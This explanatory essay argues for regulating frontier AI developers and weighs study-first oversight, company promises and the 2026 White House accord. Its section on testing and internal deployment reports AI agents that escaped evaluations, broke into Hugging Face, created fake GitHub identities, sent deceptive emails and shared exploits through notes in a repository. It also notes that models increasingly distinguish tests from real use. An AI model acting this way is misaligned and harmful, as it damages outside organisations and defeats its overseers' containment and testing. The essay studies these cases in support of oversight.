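# Arguments for regulating the developers of advanced AI, and for an oversight body that studies before it makes rules

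## What does regulating the developers of advanced AI mean?

Regulating the developers of advanced AI means placing legal duties on the organisations that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These organisations, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. The term does not cover a hospital that uses a chatbot or a start-up that sells a product built on someone else's model.

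Governments can also regulate how AI is used. Under laws that predate the technology, a medicines regulator can assess a diagnostic tool that runs on AI, and a financial regulator can examine a bank's automated lending. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach in Britain, where the government wrote in a 2022 policy paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Regulation of developers places the duty on the firm that trained the model, whatever its customers later do with it.

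Some of the best-known supporters of regulating AI developers run companies that would be regulated. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, called in 2015 for a framework to observe progress in the field. Elon Musk told US governors in 2017 that a public body should first learn what developers were doing and then write rules. In 2020 he said that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla", his own car company. Much of the technology industry has resisted regulation, as have many researchers who want models to be shared freely.

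### From training run to release

A frontier model goes through several stages before release, and a government could intervene at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data, a vast number of examples from across the internet. They can filter out dangerous knowledge at this stage, so it is the earliest point at which a rule could affect what a model can do.

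The next phase is pre-training, in which the developer runs the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's internal parameters (its "weights") change until it has absorbed a broad base of information. Few activities in software cost as much or are as easy to measure, and lawmakers have used this to set coverage thresholds, which are tests that decide who falls under a rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the European Union, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model start with the pre-training run and continue through every later phase, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines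 for GPAI Models*.

Pre-training produces a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, testing the model between rounds, until it meets their specifications. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A government that looked only at pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

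Outsiders, such as a public body or a hired evaluator, can test a model before customers use it. Good results are limited evidence of safety, because performance in such tests does not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from the real world. Testing can also be dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations in July. The institute had deliberately given two models internet access and switched off key safeguards. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

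Companies often use a finished model internally before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and finds that governance of it appears to be absent. Outsiders know little about this stage because a model used only by employees doesn't generate the complaints, reviews and news stories that a product on sale does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the regulatory gap to product law, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins and that risk comes from outside users, and under which a firm's obligations start when it enters the market. Frontier models fit this framework badly because they can change quickly during internal use, so a check is soon out of date, and because exempt research is hard to distinguish from everyday operation.

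An AI model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so a rule that applies only at the point of sale can come too late. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little human supervision, escaped an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's security researchers later traced the incident to early May and to an evaluation of an unreleased model. Agents that could not complete their assigned tasks had begun to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository, and the notes grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits.

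Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, which leaves them able to alter it, restrict access or shut it down. Or they can publish the weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government can prevent an open-weight model's spread only before publication. When developers keep control of a model, they continue to collect feedback and update it after release, so an approval given at launch may cover a model that has since changed.

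### Forms of intervention, from weakest to strongest

The mildest form of regulation is the voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised US safety officials that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new passenger vehicles by September 2022; regulators followed with a binding rule in 2024. The leading American example in AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside evaluator and make an independent board committee responsible for all of this. The accord includes no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

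Insight here means that a government knows what developers are building and what their systems can do, but has no power to tell them what to do. A well-known model in aviation is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes. The power to order airlines and manufacturers to make those changes belongs to a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly studies frontier models but does not write rules for the firms that make them. The US government has sought insight through a voluntary arrangement under which developers can hand over certain models for up to 30 days before release, but it has not published the terms. Nolan found that developers of open-weight models did not know whether they could take part.

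Oversight is insight together with the power to require, forbid or halt something. Confusing the two terms causes trouble, because an agency can know a great deal about an industry and still be unable to change anything in it, or have sweeping powers and too little knowledge to use them well. Each of the remaining forms involves some legal compulsion, though a duty only to disclose information is a borderline case, since it leaves every decision about the model with the firm.

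Mandatory disclosure is one such duty. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to register them in a public database and later post the results, so that a company cannot hide a trial that went badly. The equivalent for AI is a duty to publish safety plans or test results. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed that AI companies publish their safety protocols, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

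Incident reporting is a duty to tell the authorities about serious safety failures within a set time. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect of a medicine on the US market has 15 days to inform the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The time limit matters because the regulator may see a pattern across many reports that no single doctor or company could notice. By early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their AI models had breached another organisation's systems during testing. A reporting duty sets in advance how soon developers must report such incidents and to whom.

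In an independent audit, a party that the developer does not control checks the developer's safety claims, much as outside accountants must examine listed companies' books each year. Accountants work to detailed standards that took decades to develop, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues in Keith's account that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Listed companies also pay the accountants who check them, which creates a conflict of interest that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent in AI audits.

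Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug without the FDA's approval. It must also submit its plans before the first trial on people, and the agency then has 30 days to block the trial. A licensing scheme for AI could likewise apply to release, to internal use or to the training run itself, and the choice among these would matter as much as the decision to require a licence. The main practical difference from an audit rule is that a developer subject to audits may usually proceed unless someone finds a fault.

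The strongest regulatory power is the order to halt. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in the United States until November 2020. A government could similarly stop a training run, forbid internal use of a model or require a company to withdraw a product. Such an order would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Some members of Congress want certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" to stop their own systems after a breach, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An order to halt would be effective only if the company had such a means of stopping its system.

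The order of these forms reflects how much legal power each gives the state, which is only a rough guide to how much it changes a company's behaviour. A strict audit can constrain a firm more than a licence that officials grant to everyone who applies. Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called the unpublished US review a "de facto licensing regime", and smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would drift towards models that seem to have the government's approval. If that happens, a developer may feel unable to decline a legally optional review. Thierer's description overstates the legal position, since a firm that skips the review can still release its model, but it is a fair warning about commercial pressure.

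### Whether to regulate, and in what order

Most public argument about regulating the developers of advanced AI mixes two questions. The first is whether governments should impose binding rules on frontier developers at all, meaning legal duties whose breach carries a penalty. The second is whether a government should study the industry before it writes rules, write them now and learn from enforcing them, or do both at once. An answer to the first does not settle the second. In 2017 Musk held that rules were necessary and that insight should come before them. Someone else may want rules immediately, with study alongside. A person can also consistently favour a monitoring body while doubting that binding rules will ever do more good than harm, and a firm may call for study first because it hopes to delay regulation.

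British policy shows that a government can study AI for years without regulating its developers. In 2016 a House of Commons committee called for careful scrutiny of AI but judged that further study should come before regulation. In 2023 the government set up an institute to monitor the risks, originally called the AI Safety Institute, but refrained from regulating frontier development. A new government promised in 2024 to fill that gap, but had not yet done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. Nearly a decade of study does not show whether a government intends to regulate later or never.

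The European Union wrote its rules first and then allowed time for learning. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office was to spend a year working closely with companies to help them comply before the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce the rules. Whether study or rules come first is therefore a matter of degree, and a body that studies before it makes rules (a study-first body) is one arrangement among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime.

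### The position in early December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. At a Washington panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected one within a year, Keith reports. The accord remains voluntary, although the White House said on 3 December that its signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. States have moved faster. A trade association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, though most of these may not concern frontier developers, and Connecticut and Colorado passed more in 2026. President Trump has tried to override state AI laws by executive action, but Congress has not passed a statute that would do so. According to the European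 Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the EU's duties are in force and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The US Congress that sits in January will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its members have several AI bills to choose from but, CityNews reports, no clear consensus on which core ideas should become law.

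## Why should government regulate companies that build advanced AI?

Four arguments support regulating frontier developers. These companies can harm people who have no dealings with them, and pay for only part of the damage. Competition gives them a reason to cut back on safety. They know things about their systems that outsiders cannot. Some of the harm could be too large or too lasting to repair. A reader can reject one argument and accept the others, and they do not all justify the same kind of rule.

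### Harm to people outside the transaction

An externality is a cost that falls on people who took no part in a transaction. The argument from externalities is that a frontier model can hurt people who neither bought it nor own shares in its developer, and that the developer pays only part of the resulting cost. It assumes that a company spends on precautions only while the spending saves it money, so the developer will take fewer precautions than society would want. Government should therefore make the developer pay the full cost or require the precautions directly.

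Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $500 million. On average, the precaution saves society $50 million but saves the developer only $5 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when a developer trains a model on scraped data, people who are not its customers lose privacy, and that someone whom a system profiles wrongly may never learn why. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the point to disasters, arguing that firms profit from frontier development but do not account for the costs of catastrophic risk when they decide whether to release or scale up a model. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists,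 said that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy, but that nobody would be left to hold them liable if the same AI caused human extinction.

The externality argument is much weaker for ordinary faults. A paying customer who gets bad results can leave or sue, so the developer loses money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that safety incentives are most distorted for catastrophic accidents that go beyond product failures, with far less evidence of distortion for product accidents and frequent, minor ones. Courts can also make a company pay for harm it has caused, though no company could pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Developers create benefits they are not paid for, such as medical discoveries that other people build on, and a badly designed rule could delay them. The externality is a reason to intervene, but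 how strictly should depend on how likely and how large the harm is.

### Competition and the temptation to cut safety

One argument for regulation is that competition discourages safety work, which takes time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead. If being first to build advanced AI brings a large reward, each developer gains by cutting safety work, even if all of them would prefer everyone to be careful. Only a rule that binds them all lets each be careful without falling behind. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript of remarks to US governors in 2017, Musk said that companies "have to be racing" because a competitor with AI would crush one without it, and that regulators were needed for "all the teams in the game".

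The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 no more than a disaster.

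Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in that case the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ and *e* both set to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity (*e*) falls by half, two teams take full precautions and five run a risk of 60%.

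Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, but the narrower its lead, the less care it takes. If the lead is Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*. With μ and *e* at 1 again, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams increase the danger if capability counts for little, but they can reduce it if capability counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take risks with safety and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

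The model is a simplification in which each team picks its safety level once and cannot respond to what others do, and one winner takes everything. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, it also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, and it leaves out people outside the race. The model treats every precaution as a loss of speed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *ai arms race*, objected that developers need some safety for a product to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

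A simpler game shows what a regulator could do. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers are illustrative and give the value of each outcome to Firm A, then to Firm B.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms go fast and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

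If a government imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any firm that goes fast, going fast is worth 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while being careful is still worth 3 and 1. Any penalty above 1 makes being careful the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so they reach the outcome that both prefer. If the government binds only Firm A, Firm B still goes fast and gets 4, and A gets 1, less than it would have had in an unregulated race. A company can therefore consistently ask for a rule on the whole industry while refusing to follow the same rule alone. The penalty has to be likely as well as large. A fine of 10 that officials impose on one offender in five costs an average of 2, which is enough to deter firms, but if officials catch only one in twenty, it costs an average of 0.5 and the race continues.

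The payoffs could differ from those in the table. If racing were so dangerous that a fast firm got only 2.5 against a careful rival, neither firm would want to race while the other was careful, though neither would want to be careful alone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. The race ends at a definite limit if each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, but both may race on until disaster if they find out slowly enough. Here the firms need assurance about each other more than punishment, so a public body that could verify a halt would be useful even without heavy fines.

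This differs from the 2013 result because the information concerns whether a rival has stopped, while Armstrong's teams learned how strong their rivals were. A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), conflicts with that result more sharply. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Its firms can adjust their speed as events unfold, which Armstrong's teams cannot, so the newer model is a better guide to a contest that lasts for years. It also finds that firms can slow down without government when the hazard is high enough, but that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Economic theory has not settled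 whether fear of disaster would restrain the industry by itself.

A rule binding every AI developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe far more than one developer slowing down alone, according to a model by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and a better chance at a commercial prize. In the model, racing developers use half their computing power to make models more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on that share of computing power, chosen to maximise the firms' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts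 the risk to 6%. If one developer slows that much alone, its rivals reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, the risk falls to 57%, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit of the common rule.

In this model, limiting speed reduces risk more than requiring developers to devote more computing power to safety research. When Gan raised the share of computing power for safety research from 5% to 25% at every firm, developers raced faster, and the risk fell only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the risk was 4%. He concludes that the White House accord, which sets no such limit, would not slow the race.

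These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. When he started from 25% instead, the common rule still reduced the risk to about 4%, but below about 12% his model could no longer reproduce the racing speed he had assumed. The comparison between one restrained firm and a rule for all firms is more informative than the percentages. The common rule also does not account for consumers and everyone else outside the firms, so an agreement among developers could solve the problem of racing and still leave the public with more risk than it would accept.

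Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to a private risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. This fits the argument from competition, but the participants were not running companies, their risks fell on themselves and not on outsiders,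 and the study did not set out to test these effects.

### Knowledge that only the developer holds

Customers, neighbours and officials cannot observe how carefully a developer trained a model, what its own tests showed or what a system did in internal use. Customers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will not pay extra for safety, so a careful developer earns little from its care. Without the same facts, officials cannot tell which companies need attention. On this argument, government should require developers to disclose what they know and have someone check it.

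In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how good used cars leave the market when sellers cannot prove their quality, because buyers offer only what a poor car is worth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this to AI and concludes that audits and certificates are valuable because they are costly to fake. It adds that where the harm to outsiders is large and hard to see, disclosure alone will not restore a firm's incentive to be careful, and liability rules must do so.

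This argument holds even for people who don't expect a catastrophe. Part of the public account of the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI's own security researchers. A company that kept such findings private would have left everyone else less informed.

This argument's main weakness is that developers may not have the knowledge either. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists the inherent difficulty of assessing risks as one of the challenges of governing frontier models. A duty to disclose cannot produce facts that nobody has, so the argument has to extend to a duty to test, or to a public body that does its own testing. Officials who know less than the industry are also likely to write poor detailed rules. On its own, then, the argument supports giving government insight into AI development more strongly than it supports licensing.

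### Harm that nobody can undo

Most safety regulation is developed in response to accidents. According to the argument from irreversibility, this approach fails when the first serious accident could be too large to recover from, or when a dangerous product stays in circulation once it exists. If either is possible, government needs rules before the harm occurs, or at least the means to impose them quickly.

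*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) develops the second possibility. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, but running one takes only a few. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government could hardly prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of such a model, or advances in training methods. He thinks the spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse, while AI companies' political influence is reversible. He therefore recommends acting now to keep the option of restraint open, and considers the downsides of doing so relatively small.

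The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes systems that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify into a dangerous system, which might cover many models. The regime he wants governments to be able to adopt would also be burdensome. It would ban training above a set amount of computing, move chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. Preserving the ability to adopt it would be less burdensome, but would still require a good deal of monitoring.

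Caution can also do lasting damage. Delaying a lifesaving medicine causes deaths, and a bad regulatory system may last long after people notice its faults. But a legislature can repeal a law, whereas a developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. That difference favours acting early on models that are probably dangerous, and gives little reason to restrict the rest.

### The standard early statement of the case

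*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) brought much of this together. Its 24 listed authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. They argued that ordinary regulation, which deals with AI where people use it, would miss some of the most severe risks because frontier models have three unusual features.

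The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training or after release. For instance, users had found that some models reasoned much better when told to work step by step. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model, since users keep finding ways around its safeguards. The proliferation problem is that dangerous abilities spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them online.

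The paper proposed that governments develop safety standards, get regular information from developers, and make sure that developers comply. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was a useful start but probably insufficient, and companies have since strengthened that judgement by retreating from some of their own pledges. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that hasty rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

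Governments took up part of this programme quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that a US executive order, the EU's AI Act and a Chinese draft law all used computing power to decide which models deserved extra scrutiny. He expected requirements to grow gradually from notifying government of large training runs, to risk assessments, to approval in advance, as with rocket launches and some biological experiments. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the EU's obligations now apply.

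The evidence on the three problems has also changed. The paper stated in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear capable of severely threatening public safety. By 2026 AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, so unexpected behaviour had already caused some harm, though it was limited. The paper acknowledged that its evidence for abilities emerging suddenly was disputed, but its case does not depend on sudden jumps, because no developer can test a general-purpose model on every possible task. Its suggested trigger, a very large amount of training compute, is less useful now because much improvement comes after pre-training.

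### Aircraft, cars and drugs

In his 2017 remarks Musk pointed to industries that the public already expects government to regulate. He asked whether ordinary people would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust manufacturers not to cut corners after a poor quarter, and he mentioned that his car and rocket companies were regulated too. According to e-Discovery Team's transcript, he said that faulty drugs and bad food had harmed some people within society, whereas AI threatened civilisation itself, so regulation could not wait for accidents and public outcry as it usually did.

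Advanced AI resembles aviation and medicine in several ways. Customers cannot inspect a model's training, just as passengers cannot inspect a jet engine and patients cannot tell whether a pill is safe. Airlines and drug companies compete hard, and regulation has not stopped them from making profitable products. In some fields, regulators also oversee research that could endanger others, before there is a finished product. Anderljung and colleagues point out that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and that most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

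The three industries are regulated differently, however. A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the aviation agency, and a new drug needs approval after clinical trials. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government tests some of them and can order recalls. Citing all three therefore leaves open whether AI developers should have to wait for approval or be checked afterwards.

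The comparison also fails because advanced AI is harder to test for safety. Engineers know what an aircraft is for and how its parts break, and a drug trial tests a particular treatment on particular patients. A frontier model has no single purpose, and regulators have no comparable trial that would show it to be safe for whatever its users might try. Aviation and drug authorities learned much of what they know from disasters. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, the US Congress began requiring proof that a drug was safe before it could be sold. If Musk is right that learning from an AI disaster would be too dangerous, AI regulators must do without the source of knowledge that made the older systems work. His contrast therefore supports acting early, but makes it harder to know what the early rules should require.

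Aircraft and drugs are also easier to withdraw than open-weight models, and they change less often than AI models, so their certificates stay accurate for longer.

### What a sceptic of catastrophe can accept

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely can still accept much of the case for regulation. Data theft, fraud and break-ins harm outsiders without threatening civilisation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that the release of private information is in some sense irreversible for the person concerned, so the argument from irreversibility also applies, in a weaker form, to these smaller harms. The argument from hidden knowledge still applies in full. A sceptic can support mandatory reporting of serious incidents and independent audits of safety claims for the same reasons that justify similar requirements in other industries.

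Someone who doubts that advanced AI poses severe risks has good reason to resist a limit on the speed of development or the restrictions that Barnett describes, because the arguments for both depend on those risks. Licensing is an intermediate case. Anderljung and colleagues made it conditional on evidence of possible large-scale harm, so a sceptic can accept that condition and deny that such evidence exists.

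Product law largely misses models that a company uses only internally. Sceptics may argue that existing laws on privacy, fraud, computer crime and defective products already cover the ordinary harms, but this argument is weaker for those models than for products on sale.

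## Can promises, lawsuits and soft standards do the job instead?

People who agree that frontier developers should take more care may still doubt that government has to write the rules. Companies can promise to behave well, courts can make them pay for the harm they do, and professional or industry bodies can publish standards that carry no legal penalty. There is more evidence on promises than on the other two, because the leading developers have been making them to governments since 2023.

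### The record of company promises

Voluntary promises have some advantages over law. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues note that companies can try out different ways of keeping a promise, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes, without giving figures, that those firms became much more interested in the practice once a few recruits had done so.

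Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that AI companies were keeping their promises to the White House. Fifteen companies agreed to eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights from theft. The team divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and checked each against what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

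The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, Anthropic was second at 80.0%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US testing body examine their models.

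The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only 17% fits their other numbers, since three companies scored 66.7% and the other two scored at most 33.3% each.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes it impossible to detect child abuse. The scores do not show whether the promises changed anything, because companies might have done the same without them. The study's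 firmest finding is that outsiders could not tell, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the companies.

A company's own written promise can be more exact. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

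Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic said that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. One executive told *TIME*, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was replacing hard limits on releasing models with arguments that it found reasonable itself.

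In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes goals that it does not treat as binding. It has also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, an automated method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards, on 6 October, almost three months early. This information is useful, but the company sets the goals and grades its own progress. By its own account, it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it dropped the pledge before the most demanding safeguards were required.

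Companies have nevertheless held back without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Restraint may therefore cost a company less than models of an AI race assume, though a one-day rise in the share price is weak evidence. Training and internal use can also continue during a pause in general release.

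The people making these promises do not think they are enough. OpenAI complains in the same statement that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

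### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord's monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, along with controls to stop models from breaking into other systems.

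Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but noted that it left questions unanswered. The strongest arguments for the accord are that it asks for outside checks, which most of the 2023 commitments lacked, and that it could become a draft for legislation. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

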